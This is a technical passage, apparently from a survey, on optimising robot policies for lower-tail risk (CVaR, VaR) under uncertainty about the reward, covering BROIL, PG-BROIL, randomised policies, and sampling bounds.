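The immediate regret is 2 in the first state and 10 in the second, so it correctly attributes most of the loss to the second state. It also bounds the total loss, because a policy whose immediate regret is at most (1−γ)ε in every state loses at most ε overall. The new method, PAC-EIG, compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative and uses the immediate regret to label it correct, approximately correct or not correct. It then requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about these labels.

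The convergence proof has three steps. If no policy is PAC yet, then in at least one state the policy's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being wrong by (1−γ)ε or more. Watching the expert in that state must reveal some minimum amount of information, because an expert who follows the softmax model chooses differently depending on whether the policy's action is right. And the learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it can't go on gaining that minimum forever. For |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

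$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

The bound is useless for predicting how many demonstrations the method will need. For one experiment, with a 10×10 grid, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 trillion demonstrations, but 50 were often enough for a version of the method that gives more weight to states the policy visits. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. The theorem is useful because it shows that the method can't get stuck, as an earlier method can. The earlier method queries states where the expert's action is hardest to predict, so it will keep repeating a pointless query forever in a state where all actions are equally good.

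ActiveVaR performed better on the grids than the two-state example suggests. On an 8×8 grid where the agent may start anywhere, it roughly matched the new methods. On the 10×10 grid, which has only two starting states, it did worse than the version weighted by visits but about as well as the unweighted one. Knowing which states the policy will reach therefore seems to have mattered more for reducing the loss in that grid than assigning each loss to the right decision.

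## Optimising a policy for the lower tail

A performance bound evaluates an existing policy. The same sampled rewards can also be used to choose a policy that maximises a lower-tail score, such as VaR or CVaR. Maximising CVaR takes little more work than ordinary planning, while maximising VaR can be intractable.

### Why VaR is hard to optimise

Suppose the reward posterior consists of 100 equally likely samples and α = 0.95. A policy's VaR is at least x if its return reaches x under at least 95 of them. The other five returns don't matter, so optimising VaR includes choosing which five rewards to ignore. Once those are fixed, maximising the lowest of the remaining 95 returns is a linear program, which is easy to solve. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards out of 100, and the best policy for one choice may be poor for another.

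In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that some versions of the problem of optimising VaR can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the version with uncertain rewards is NP-hard for general distributions but tractable for a Gaussian one. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian, so is a policy's expected return, and at α = 0.95 its VaR is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. The optimiser then doesn't have to choose which possible reward functions to disregard, and standard solvers can handle the problem. However, *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out that this approach needs the precise reward distribution as an input, and a posterior inferred from demonstrations is rarely Gaussian. There is also little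 reason to prefer VaR in the Gaussian case, because CVaR has the same form, with 2.06 standard deviations instead of 1.645.

CVaR gives the optimiser no such choice. With the 100 samples, it is the average of the policy's five lowest returns, which is the same as the policy's lowest average return over any five of the sampled rewards. Each of these averages is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The minimum of these functions is piecewise linear and concave, so it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck.

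### The BROIL linear program

BROIL searches over occupancies instead of action probabilities. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is then a simple sum,

$$\rho(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

which is linear in u. The occupancies also have to fit the way the environment works. For every state s,

$$\sum_a u(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a').$$

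The left side counts the discounted visits to s. The right side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted arrivals from other states (or from s itself). Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these flow constraints are the occupancies of some policy, and dividing gives that policy back:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{u(s,a)}{\sum_b u(s,b)}.$$

If the policy never reaches s, this ratio is zero divided by zero, and the program doesn't determine an action there. A designer should add a fallback in case something unexpected puts the robot in such a state.

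CVaR enters through the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which subtracts a penalty for returns below a level σ. The shortfall (σ − X)₊ isn't linear, but one extra variable per sampled reward fixes that. Let ψᵢ(u) be the policy's performance under reward i, and zᵢ its shortfall. For N equally likely samples, Brown and colleagues solve

$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\;\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i(u)+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\Big)$$

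subject to the flow constraints, u ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ(u) and zᵢ ≥ 0. Every zᵢ lowers the objective, so the solver makes each one as small as its constraints allow, which is exactly the shortfall. The appendix of the paper prints a plus sign in front of the z term. With a plus sign, the solver could increase the objective without limit by raising z, so an implementation needs the minus sign.

The performance ψᵢ can be the return itself or the return relative to a demonstrator, since the comparison only subtracts a constant for each i. The program doesn't require rewards to be linear in known features, though one reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues worried that the method does. The program uses each sampled reward as a list of numbers, one for each state and action, which can come from any source. Linear features mainly help with inferring the posterior and estimating the demonstrator's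 return.

The same reviewer raised a more serious limitation, which is size. The program has one variable for every state–action pair, plus N + 1 more, and it requires the transition probabilities. Brown and colleagues solved a 60×60 grid (3,600 states) in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. They compare this with two hours for an earlier method on a similar grid, but that method handles chance events under a known reward, which is a harder problem. The earlier method may not have solved that problem, since *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work showed the method's way of breaking CVaR into steps doesn't recover the true optimal policy.

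The program stays linear because only the rewards are uncertain. If the transition probabilities were uncertain too, each hypothesis would have its own flow constraints, and the same policy would have different occupancies under each. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) draws the same distinction for worst-case planning, which can be intractable but takes polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain and the sets of possible rewards are reasonably simple.

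### When to replace a machine part

Brown and colleagues first tried BROIL on a standard robust planning problem. A factory has many machines whose parts are expensive to replace, but a machine left to age may suffer damage. The model has four states, one for each stage of ageing, and two actions, replacing the parts or doing nothing. The starting state is uniformly random and the discount factor is 0.95. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low average and a tail that grows longer as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so the 2,000 sampled rewards come from these prior distributions.

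At λ = 1, the best policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, the policy starts to replace them with some probability. At λ = 0, where only CVaR counts, it always replaces them in the fourth state and sometimes in the second and third. Brown and colleagues report that giving up a small amount of expected return greatly improves CVaR.

With α set to 0.99, the tail consists of 20 of the 2,000 samples. The solver can overfit to those 20, so the CVaR it reports will be too high on average. Scoring the finished policy on a fresh set of samples is an easy way to check for this, because scoring takes far less computation than optimising.

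### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Its objective is linear in the policy's occupancies, and the possible occupancies form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, so the objective reaches its maximum at a corner. CVaR is concave in the occupancies and may reach its maximum only away from the corners, in which case the optimal policy must randomise.

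A robot can go north or south, and two reward hypotheses are equally likely. With α = 0.5, the tail contains the worse hypothesis.

| Policy | Return under H₁ | Return under H₂ | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| South | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| North with probability ¼ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixture's CVaR is twice that of always going south and four times that of always going north. The mixture remains the best policy for any λ below ⅔, at which point the solution switches abruptly to always going north.

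Mixing helps only if the options do badly under different hypotheses. If south returned 3 under both, any chance of going north would lower the return under H₂, and the policy with the highest CVaR would always go south. In the factory, both actions have uncertain costs, so a mixture can help.

The mixture is also an optimal policy for a single blended reward of one third H₁ and two thirds H₂, but so is every other policy, since both routes return 4 under the blend. A planner that had only the blended reward might go north every time, which gives a CVaR of 1. Finding the right reward to plan for is therefore not enough to optimise CVaR. Linear programming solvers return the weights of the blend along with the solution, and these are worth checking because they show which hypotheses influence the policy.

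### Whether a coin toss protects anyone

One objection is that the robot makes its trip only once. If H₂ is true, it will get either 1 or 5, but BROIL counts this as 4 because it uses the expected return under each reward, which averages over the coin toss. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) describes randomisation as a hedge that trades ambiguity for chance, but someone who has to live with the result of a single trip may not want to make that trade.

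If the toss counts as part of the risk, the mixture returns 1 with probability ⅛, 2 with probability ⅜, 5 with probability ⅜ and 10 with probability ⅛. Its worst half averages 1.75, which is below the 2 the robot would get by always going south. In general, when the toss counts, a mixture never has a better CVaR than the best of its parts, because for any fixed σ its expected shortfall is the weighted average of theirs. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) proves a version for decisions over many steps, showing that its CVaR equations have a solution in deterministic rules when the random choice of action is part of the risk.

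The same problem arises with other objectives. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers objectives that, like BROIL's, are not linear in the occupancies. The usual formulation scores the average over infinitely many runs, but in practice people care about a finite number, often one, and the two scores can differ significantly. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that this mismatch exists in general for discounted tasks that never end.

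The objection has less force when the same decision comes up many times under the same true reward. If 100 robots each go north with probability ¼, their average return will be close to 4 under either hypothesis, with a standard deviation of 0.35 under H₁ and 0.17 under H₂. Sending exactly 25 of them north, rather than randomising, would be better still. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) makes this distinction between randomising one choice and diversifying over many cases. The factory has many machines, so it is a case of diversification, and BROIL's policy makes sense there. A single long run can have the same effect. For long-run average objectives, *The Number of Trials Matters* finds no mismatch when the process has only one set of states in which it can settle. Discounting weakens this effect, because a discount factor of 0.95 puts 64% of the weight on the first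 20 steps.

If a decision will be made only once, the designer might ban randomisation, but this makes the optimisation hard again. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves this with a two-step task. Chance first leads to one of 3n states, with different probabilities. The policy then chooses one of n exits. Each exit pays 1, except that one of them, which could be any, might pay 0. In the worst case, the policy loses the payment at the exit it is most likely to use, so it should spread its probability evenly across the exits. A randomised policy can do this simply by choosing each exit with probability 1/n. A deterministic policy has to divide the 3n probabilities into n groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

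The proof concerns the worst case, but it also applies to BROIL because CVaR over a finite set of equally likely rewards equals the worst case once α is high enough. For the two-step problem with one uncertain payment, Wu and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best achievable result. For longer tasks in which several payments may fail, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP.

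Integer programming can find the best deterministic policy for small problems. For larger ones, a designer can take BROIL's randomised policy, try some deterministic policies close to it and compare their CVaRs. If nearly all of the improvement comes from randomising and the robot will act only once, the higher CVaR shouldn't count as extra safety.

### When the agent learns more about the reward

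BROIL fixes the whole policy in advance, using the initial posterior. If the agent later learns more about the reward, the policy may look wrong, even if the plan allowed for that information.

An agent faces four equally likely hypotheses, H₁ to H₄, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. Under H₃ and H₄, the return is −10 whatever the agent does. Under H₁ and H₂, the agent can play safe and get 4 either way, or gamble and get 12 under H₁ and 0 under H₂. Before it chooses, it will learn whether the true hypothesis is one of H₁ and H₂ or one of H₃ and H₄.

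When the agent makes its plan, H₃ and H₄ fill the tail, so CVaR is −10 with or without the gamble. The mean is −2 with the gamble and −3 without it, so the gamble scores higher, at −6 against −6.5. If the agent then learns that either H₁ or H₂ is true, the tail becomes the worse of those two, and CVaR is 4 for playing safe and 0 for gambling. Playing safe now scores higher, at 4 against 3. Both calculations are correct. The preference reverses because the gamble's worse result under H₁ and H₂ did not affect the original CVaR, since H₃ and H₄ were worse still and already filled the tail.

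This property is called time inconsistency, and every way of removing it has drawbacks. One option is to apply the risk measure at every step, which gives consistent plans. Muni and colleagues call this nested risk and note that it need not correspond to the lower tail of the total return and often leads to overly conservative behaviour. Another is to keep BROIL's objective and replan whenever the posterior changes. That seems right for a robot that people can correct, since once they have ruled out H₃ and H₄, those hypotheses give it no reason to gamble. But replanning can change what the robot will do, so any performance bound computed for the original plan no longer applies and has to be recomputed.

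BROIL's policies need only the current state, as long as the agent receives no information about the reward while acting. BROIL uses only expected returns, which depend only on the policy's occupancies, and any policy that uses the history has the same occupancies as some policy that uses only the current state, though the latter may have to randomise. By contrast, when the reward is known and the risk comes from chance, the best policy for CVaR generally depends on how much reward the agent has collected so far.

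### Policy gradients for continuous control

The linear program is no use for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics. Javed and colleagues therefore developed PG-BROIL, which optimises the same objective by policy gradient. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, estimate how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average in that state (its advantage), and adjust the policy to make the better actions more likely. PG-BROIL repeats these steps:

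1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Score each trajectory under all N sampled rewards, and average over trajectories to get the expected return vᵢ under each reward.
3. Evaluate the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at each of the N values vᵢ, and let σ\* be the one that maximises it.
4. For each recorded action, combine its advantages Aᵢ under the N rewards into a single weight.
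5. Adjust the policy to make actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

The weight in step 4 is

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^N P(r_i)\,A_i\left(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf 1[v_i\le\sigma^*]\right),$$

where the indicator **1**[·] is 1 if reward i is in the tail and 0 otherwise. With 20 equally likely rewards, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the bracket equals 7.3 for the two rewards in the tail and 0.3 for the other 18. The tail then supplies 73% of the total weight. At λ = 1 every bracket equals 1, and the method reduces to ordinary policy gradient on the mean reward.

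Advantages are linear in the reward, so each update is an ordinary policy-gradient step on a weighted sum of the rewards. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights change with the policy, and the hypotheses under which the current policy does worst get extra weight in the next update. The updates need no more experience from the environment, because the same trajectories can be evaluated under all N rewards.

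Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with hand-written priors. In one task, a point moves across a plane towards a goal, with a region of uncertain reward in the way. Entering the region gives a reward of 40 or 50 with combined probability 0.7, nothing with probability 0.2, −40 with probability 0.05 and −500 with probability 0.05, for an average of +5. (As printed, the reward formula subtracts these amounts, which would make the region bad on average.) At high λ the point goes straight through the region, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoids it, and at low λ it takes a longer path almost entirely outside it.

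At α = 0.96, the tail covers 4% of the probability and the disastrous hypothesis has 5%, so CVaR for any policy that enters the region is its worst-case return. The weight formula isn't quite right in such cases, because it counts the hypothesis in full and gives it a tail weight of 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, when the total should be 1. The tests also include the cart-and-pole benchmark, with seven hypotheses and α = 0.95, and the tail again holds only one hypothesis. In both tasks, PG-BROIL was in effect trading off average return against worst-case return.

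### TrashBot and Boxing

In the TrashBot task, a robot should pick up pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. The reward is a weighted sum of three features, which record whether the robot is in the white area, whether it is in the grey area and whether it picks up trash. The data are three comparisons between pairs of trajectories for which one of the researchers steered the robot by hand. Three comparisons are too few to show whether the preferred trajectories were better because they collected trash or because they spent more time in the white area.

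The table shows averages per episode of 100 steps, over ten training runs.

| Method | What it optimises | Trash collected | Steps in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Matching the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | Fooling a classifier that tells its behaviour from the demonstrations | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | As GAIL, with CVaR over trajectories | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference-based RL | The most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
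| Bayesian REX | The posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR, α = 0.95, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

PG-BROIL collected more than twice as much trash as any other method. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the reward weights on white. The mean reward values a step on white about as much as a piece of trash, so it gives the robot little incentive to collect trash. But many of the sampled rewards have a negative weight on white, and a policy that just stays on white does badly under them. PG-BROIL emphasises those samples until the robot starts collecting trash.

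The result is impressive, but I would hesitate to call it a clean demonstration of protection against a wrong reward.

The most likely reward gave trash a large weight and white only a small positive one, yet the policy trained on it collected just 2.6 pieces of trash. Collecting trash must have been the better strategy under that reward, so training failed to find it, and Javed and colleagues suspect that it got stuck in a local maximum. PG-BROIL may have done well partly because its blended reward was easier to learn from. Training the single-reward policies for longer would help to test this.

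The setup also limits what can be concluded from these results. The posterior had only 20 samples, so at α = 0.95 the tail was a single reward. The results are for the value of λ that performed best. In a separate test with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area, so the 0.1 in the table may understate the time it spends there.

In the Atari game Boxing, the agent learned from three preferences between recordings of mediocre play. The features were hitting the opponent, getting hit and keeping away. The mean reward and the most likely reward both put a high weight on hitting and don't account for the danger of staying close enough to get hit. PG-BROIL also takes the other reward hypotheses into account, and so it learned to land punches while avoiding the opponent's. Its average score, hits landed minus hits taken, was 23.9,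 while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. The gap is large, but PG-BROIL's score comes from three training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5, and is again for the best λ (0.3).

### Instability at small λ

PG-BROIL becomes unreliable when λ is close to 0. In the grey-region task, the policy trained with λ = 0.2 was better overall than the one trained with λ = 0, with no loss in mean return or CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the indicator in the weight formula, which switches hypotheses abruptly in and out of the tail.

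The choice between north and south shows how this can happen. If the probability of going north is just under ¼, H₁ is the worse hypothesis, and at λ = 0 the whole update pushes the policy towards north. Just over ¼, H₂ is worse and the whole update pushes the policy towards south. The slope of the objective is 8 below ¼ and −4 above it, however close the policy is to the optimum, so the policy keeps overshooting. With λ = 0.5 the slopes are 5 and −1, so it overshoots less.

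Javed and colleagues tried replacing CVaR with entropic risk, which has no abrupt switch:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_a[X]=-\frac1a\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-aX}\big].$$

Here a larger a means more caution. Each hypothesis's weight is proportional to its probability times e^(−avᵢ), so the weights change smoothly as the policy changes. The smoother weighting made little difference. Stability on the cart-and-pole task was similar, and the best λ for TrashBot was 0.7 instead of 0.8. In the grey-region task, the most cautious policies cut through the edge of the region, which the CVaR policies had avoided. These results suggest that the abrupt switch may not be the main problem.

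Entropic risk also depends on the scale of the rewards. With a = 1 and two equally likely hypotheses that return 4 and 0, the worse one gets 98% of the weight. Dividing all the rewards by ten reduces that to 60%, while CVaR's weights stay the same. This is a drawback when the scale of the rewards is partly a convention.

A simpler remedy would be to use more posterior samples. With 1,000 samples at α = 0.95, one reward entering or leaving the tail changes only 2% of the tail's weight. When the rewards are linear in a few features, the extra samples take little computation, because the agent can estimate advantages once per feature and combine them for any number of sampled rewards.

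### Newer CVaR optimisers

Two papers from 2026 improve CVaR optimisation for a different setting, in which there is a single reward function and the risk comes from chance. The tail then consists of trajectories, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes three problems this causes. The standard method learns only from the worst trajectories, so at α = 0.9 it uses two from a batch of 20. It never learns from successful trajectories, a problem known as blindness to success. The gradient also vanishes if all the trajectories in the tail have the same return.

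Several methods are designed to learn from every trajectory. Return capping (2025) replaces each return above a target level with that level, then optimises the average as usual. Luo and Delage instead add a second term to the objective, the average VaR over all the levels within the tail. This average equals CVaR, so the objective is unchanged, but VaR has a step-by-step equation that allows learning from all the data.

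Luo and Delage tested their method in a maze where the short route crosses a cell whose reward is random, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. The standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping achieved high returns but didn't always learn the safe route, while the new method quickly settled on it. Luo and Delage haven't proved that the VaR part of their algorithm converges from an arbitrary start.

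A known way to optimise CVaR is to give the agent a running tally of its rewards and penalise any shortfall from a target at the end, but this delays feedback. Muni and colleagues instead apply the change in the shortfall penalty at every step. These changes add up to the same total penalty, apart from a constant, but give the agent useful feedback much earlier.

PG-BROIL largely avoids the problems that these methods address. Its tail consists of reward hypotheses, and it scores every trajectory under all of them, so it discards no experience even at λ = 0. A trajectory that does well under a tail hypothesis contributes as much as one that does badly. The gradient can still vanish if the agent's actions make no difference under any hypothesis in the tail, but return capping wouldn't help with that. The running tally doesn't carry over directly either, because an agent that is unsure of its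 reward function can't observe how much reward it has collected.

The newer methods could help with the one-off decisions where BROIL's randomisation gives no real protection. During training, one could draw a reward hypothesis at random for each episode, hide it from the agent and optimise CVaR over the resulting returns. The risk measure would then cover uncertainty about the reward, chance in the environment and the policy's own randomness. Scoring each trajectory under every hypothesis would also waste less data, since 20 trajectories and 20 reward hypotheses give 400 returns, 40 of them in the tail at α = 0.9. Luo and Delage's method would suit this best, because its final policy depends only on the current state. Neither paper tests this approach with a reward posterior.

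## Choosing the tail level and the weight on average performance

The designer must choose the tail level α and the blend weight λ for the optimisers in the previous section. Neither demonstrations nor preferences determine these values, which can change an agent's behaviour as much as the data do.

### What α means

A second formula for CVaR, known as its dual form, makes α easier to interpret. Suppose hypothesis i has posterior probability pᵢ and the policy's expected return under it is xᵢ. Then

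$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\min_{q}\sum_i q_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{1-\alpha},\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

The qᵢ are a second set of probabilities, chosen to make the policy's average return as low as possible without making any hypothesis more than 1/(1−α) times as probable as it was. That factor is 10 at α = 0.9, 20 at α = 0.95 and 100 at α = 0.99.

The minimizing distribution puts as much probability as the limit allows on the worst hypothesis, then on the next worst, and so on until the total is 1. Each hypothesis contributes pᵢ/(1−α), so the total reaches 1 when the hypotheses included have a combined posterior probability of 1−α. The result is the average over the worst 1−α share, which is CVaR. For policy A in the first section, with ten equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.8, the limit is 0.5 per hypothesis, so half the probability goes on the return of −20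 and half on the return of 2. This gives −9, as before.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) uses this form for a known reward, where the reweighting applies to chance outcomes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train policies that tolerate errors in a model of the environment. Over reward hypotheses, it makes α a limit on how far to distrust the posterior. (Both papers write α for the size of the tail, so their 0.05 is 0.95 here. It is worth checking which convention a piece of code uses before copying a value.)

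The dual form also shows that CVaR is a lower bound on a policy's true performance whenever the true reward has posterior probability of at least 1−α. The limit on the true reward's new probability is then at least 1, so one permitted reweighting puts all the probability on it. The average under that reweighting is the policy's true performance, and CVaR is the lowest average under any permitted reweighting. The bound holds for every policy at once, including one that an optimiser picked for its high CVaR.

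For a discrete set of hypotheses, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a way to meet that condition. It proves that, with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrive. This requires that the true hypothesis is in the set and that the data follow the assumed model. With 100 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.0005, so α would have to be 0.9995. This is very cautious, since data usually make the true hypothesis more probable.

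A continuous posterior gives every individual reward a probability of zero, so the guarantee never applies, but a weaker version does. CVaR is at most the policy's average return over any set of rewards with posterior probability 1−α or more, and one can choose a set around the true reward. If the policy's return varies by at most ε within that set, its true return is at least CVaR minus ε.

With many features, though, a set that large may have to include rewards quite unlike the true one. For example, if the reward has a vector of 64 weights with an L2 norm of 1, and the posterior is still uniform over all directions, the 5% of weight vectors closest to the true one include some at an angle of 78° to it, which are nearly unrelated to it. Sampling from the posterior doesn't solve this problem. Each of 1,000 samples is assigned a probability of 0.001, but the true reward is almost certainly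 not among them.

Under a correct continuous posterior, a fixed policy's true return is at least VaR, and therefore at least CVaR, with posterior probability α or more. If returns are normally distributed across the posterior, the probability of exceeding CVaR at α = 0.95 is about 98%.

### Whether to enter the grey region

In the grey-region task from Javed and colleagues, the decision can depend strongly on α and λ. In a version simplified to a single choice, the agent can stay out and get 0, or enter and get an uncertain bonus b.

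| Bonus b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean is +5, so an agent that ignores risk enters. The margin is small, because the mean would be zero if the worst value were −600 instead of −500. The next table gives the CVaR of entering and the value of λ above which entering scores higher than staying out on the blended objective. The last column is for a variant of the task in which staying out means taking a detour with a reward of −200.

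| α | CVaR of entering | Enter if λ exceeds (staying out is free) | Enter if λ exceeds (detour costs 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −38 | 0.88 | Enters at any λ |
| 0.8 | −135 | 0.96 | Enters at any λ |
| 0.9 | −270 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | −500 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | −500 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

At α = 0.9, for example, the worst 10% is half −500 and half −40, which averages −270. The blended score for entering is 5λ − 270(1−λ), which is positive only if λ is above about 0.98. A designer who sets λ to 0.9 may expect the agent to mostly follow the average, but it stays out. With λ = 0, CVaR reaches zero only when α falls to 0.1, so the agent stays out at any higher, more cautious α.

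The thresholds are so high because staying out has a return of 0 and entering has an average return of only 5. They are considerably lower when staying out means taking a detour with a large negative return. If the detour's return is −200, an agent with α = 0.8 enters at any λ, because even a CVaR of −135 is better than −200. This may explain why Javed and colleagues found that λ had little effect on behaviour unless α was above 0.8. Their finding is not a general rule, because when staying out has a return of 0, α = 0.5 is already enough to change the decision at most values of λ.

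Every hypothesis here has a probability of at least 0.05, so at α = 0.95 the worst hypothesis already fills the tail. CVaR is then a lower bound on performance whichever bonus is the true one, and raising α to 0.99 doesn't change it. At α = 0.9, CVaR is −270, which isn't a lower bound because performance under the worst hypothesis is −500.

CVaR is much less sensitive to α when the posterior is smooth. If the returns are normally distributed, CVaR is 1.75 posterior standard deviations below the mean at α = 0.9, 2.06 at α = 0.95 and 2.67 at α = 0.99. The exact value of α therefore matters most when the posterior includes a few distinct disastrous outcomes.

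The designer doesn't need to lower α as data accumulate. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a fixed α the penalty for uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Their agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities. If the reward is uncertain instead, the penalty should shrink at the same rate, except for any part due to ambiguity that more data can't resolve.

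### Sampling error in the tail

These calculations used exact probabilities, but a real posterior is usually represented by samples. The factory problem's 2,000 samples left 20 in the tail at α = 0.99 and would leave only two at α = 0.999. At α = 0.9995 and above, CVaR is the lowest sampled return.

That minimum depends on the number of samples. For a normal distribution, the lowest of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below, and the lowest of 10,000 is 3.9 below. Near α = 1, the number of samples therefore determines how cautious the agent is, although the designer probably chose that number for convenience.

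Wang and Zhou deliberately use about 1/(1−α) samples, which makes the CVaR estimate equal to the sample minimum whenever 1/(1−α) is a whole number. The randomness of a small sample makes their agent explore, which is useful because it learns as it acts, but that randomness doesn't help a robot that should avoid a disaster.

Estimates of CVaR from samples are also too high on average. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula takes a maximum over σ, and maximising over a noisy sample favours values of σ for which the noise is positive. For example, with 20 samples of the bonus b, as many as in the TrashBot posterior, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.95 is the sample minimum. This is −500 about 64% of the time, −40 about 24% of the time and 0 about 12% of the time. The average estimate is therefore −330, although the true CVaR is −500.

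Larger samples reduce both problems. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 2.5/√N posterior standard deviations at α = 0.95 and 4.6/√N at α = 0.99. With 2,000 independent samples, the errors are about 0.06 and 0.10, which are small enough for most purposes. They are larger for distributions with long tails, like the factory's costs.

### Choosing a policy on the same samples

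Optimisation adds to the overestimate by overfitting to the sample, and the effect can be large even with few policies. Suppose a robot must pick one of ten routes. Each route has its own rare hypothesis, with probability 0.02, under which it returns −100, and it returns 0 otherwise. All ten have a true CVaR of −40 at α = 0.95. In a sample of 50 rewards, there is a 36% chance that a given route's bad hypothesis doesn't appear, and about a 99% chance that this happens for at least one of the ten. The optimiser will therefore almost always find a route with an apparent CVaR of 0.

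In 2,000 fresh samples from a separate chain, the chosen route's bad hypothesis would appear about 40 times, and the estimate would be close to −40. But if the designer switches to a different policy because of these scores, the samples have become part of the selection, and the designer needs another fresh set to score the final policy.

If setting samples aside is impractical, one can use a bound that accounts for selection. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) derives such a bound for the case where the same data are used to choose a hypothesis and estimate its CVaR. For linear rewards, drawing more samples is usually simpler.

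### A guarantee for CVaR

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds that account for finite sampling. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls them state of the art and shows that they are a special case of a more general framework. As *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains, they rest on replacing the sampled distribution with another that is, with the chosen confidence, worse than the true one at every level. For returns, the procedure is:

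1. Compute ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2N) for N independent samples and confidence 1−δ. With that confidence, the sample understates the probability of falling below any given return by at most ε.
2. Take a share ε of the probability away from the best samples and put it on L, the lowest return that is possible at all.
3. Calculate the CVaR of the altered distribution.

The tail then contains a share ε at L, and the worst samples make up the rest. For linear rewards whose weights have an L2 norm of 1, L is minus the L2 norm of the policy's feature-count vector, so a limit is always available.

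If ε is at least 1−α, the bound places the whole tail at L and is uninformative. Avoiding this at 95% confidence takes 600 samples at α = 0.95 and about 15,000 at α = 0.99. The order-statistic bound on VaR needs only 59 and 299, respectively. The factory's 2,000 samples would therefore give no guarantee for CVaR at α = 0.99.

The bound can be loose even above these minimums. Suppose L is −100 and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.95 is −20. With 2,000 samples, the bound assigns 55% of the tail to L and is −64 at best. With 100,000 samples, it assigns 8% to L and rises to about −26.

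The published paper wrongly stated that the upper bound on the CVaR of a loss does not depend on the largest possible loss. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest, so a guarantee on returns requires knowing the worst possible return but not the best. Thomas also notes that the bound's margin grows as 1/(1−α), while the margin of a 2007 inequality grows only as 1/√(1−α), so the 2007 inequality may be tighter when α is very high. If the worst possible return is unknown, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) gives bounds that rely on assumptions about how quickly the tail falls off.

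### Stakes and conventions

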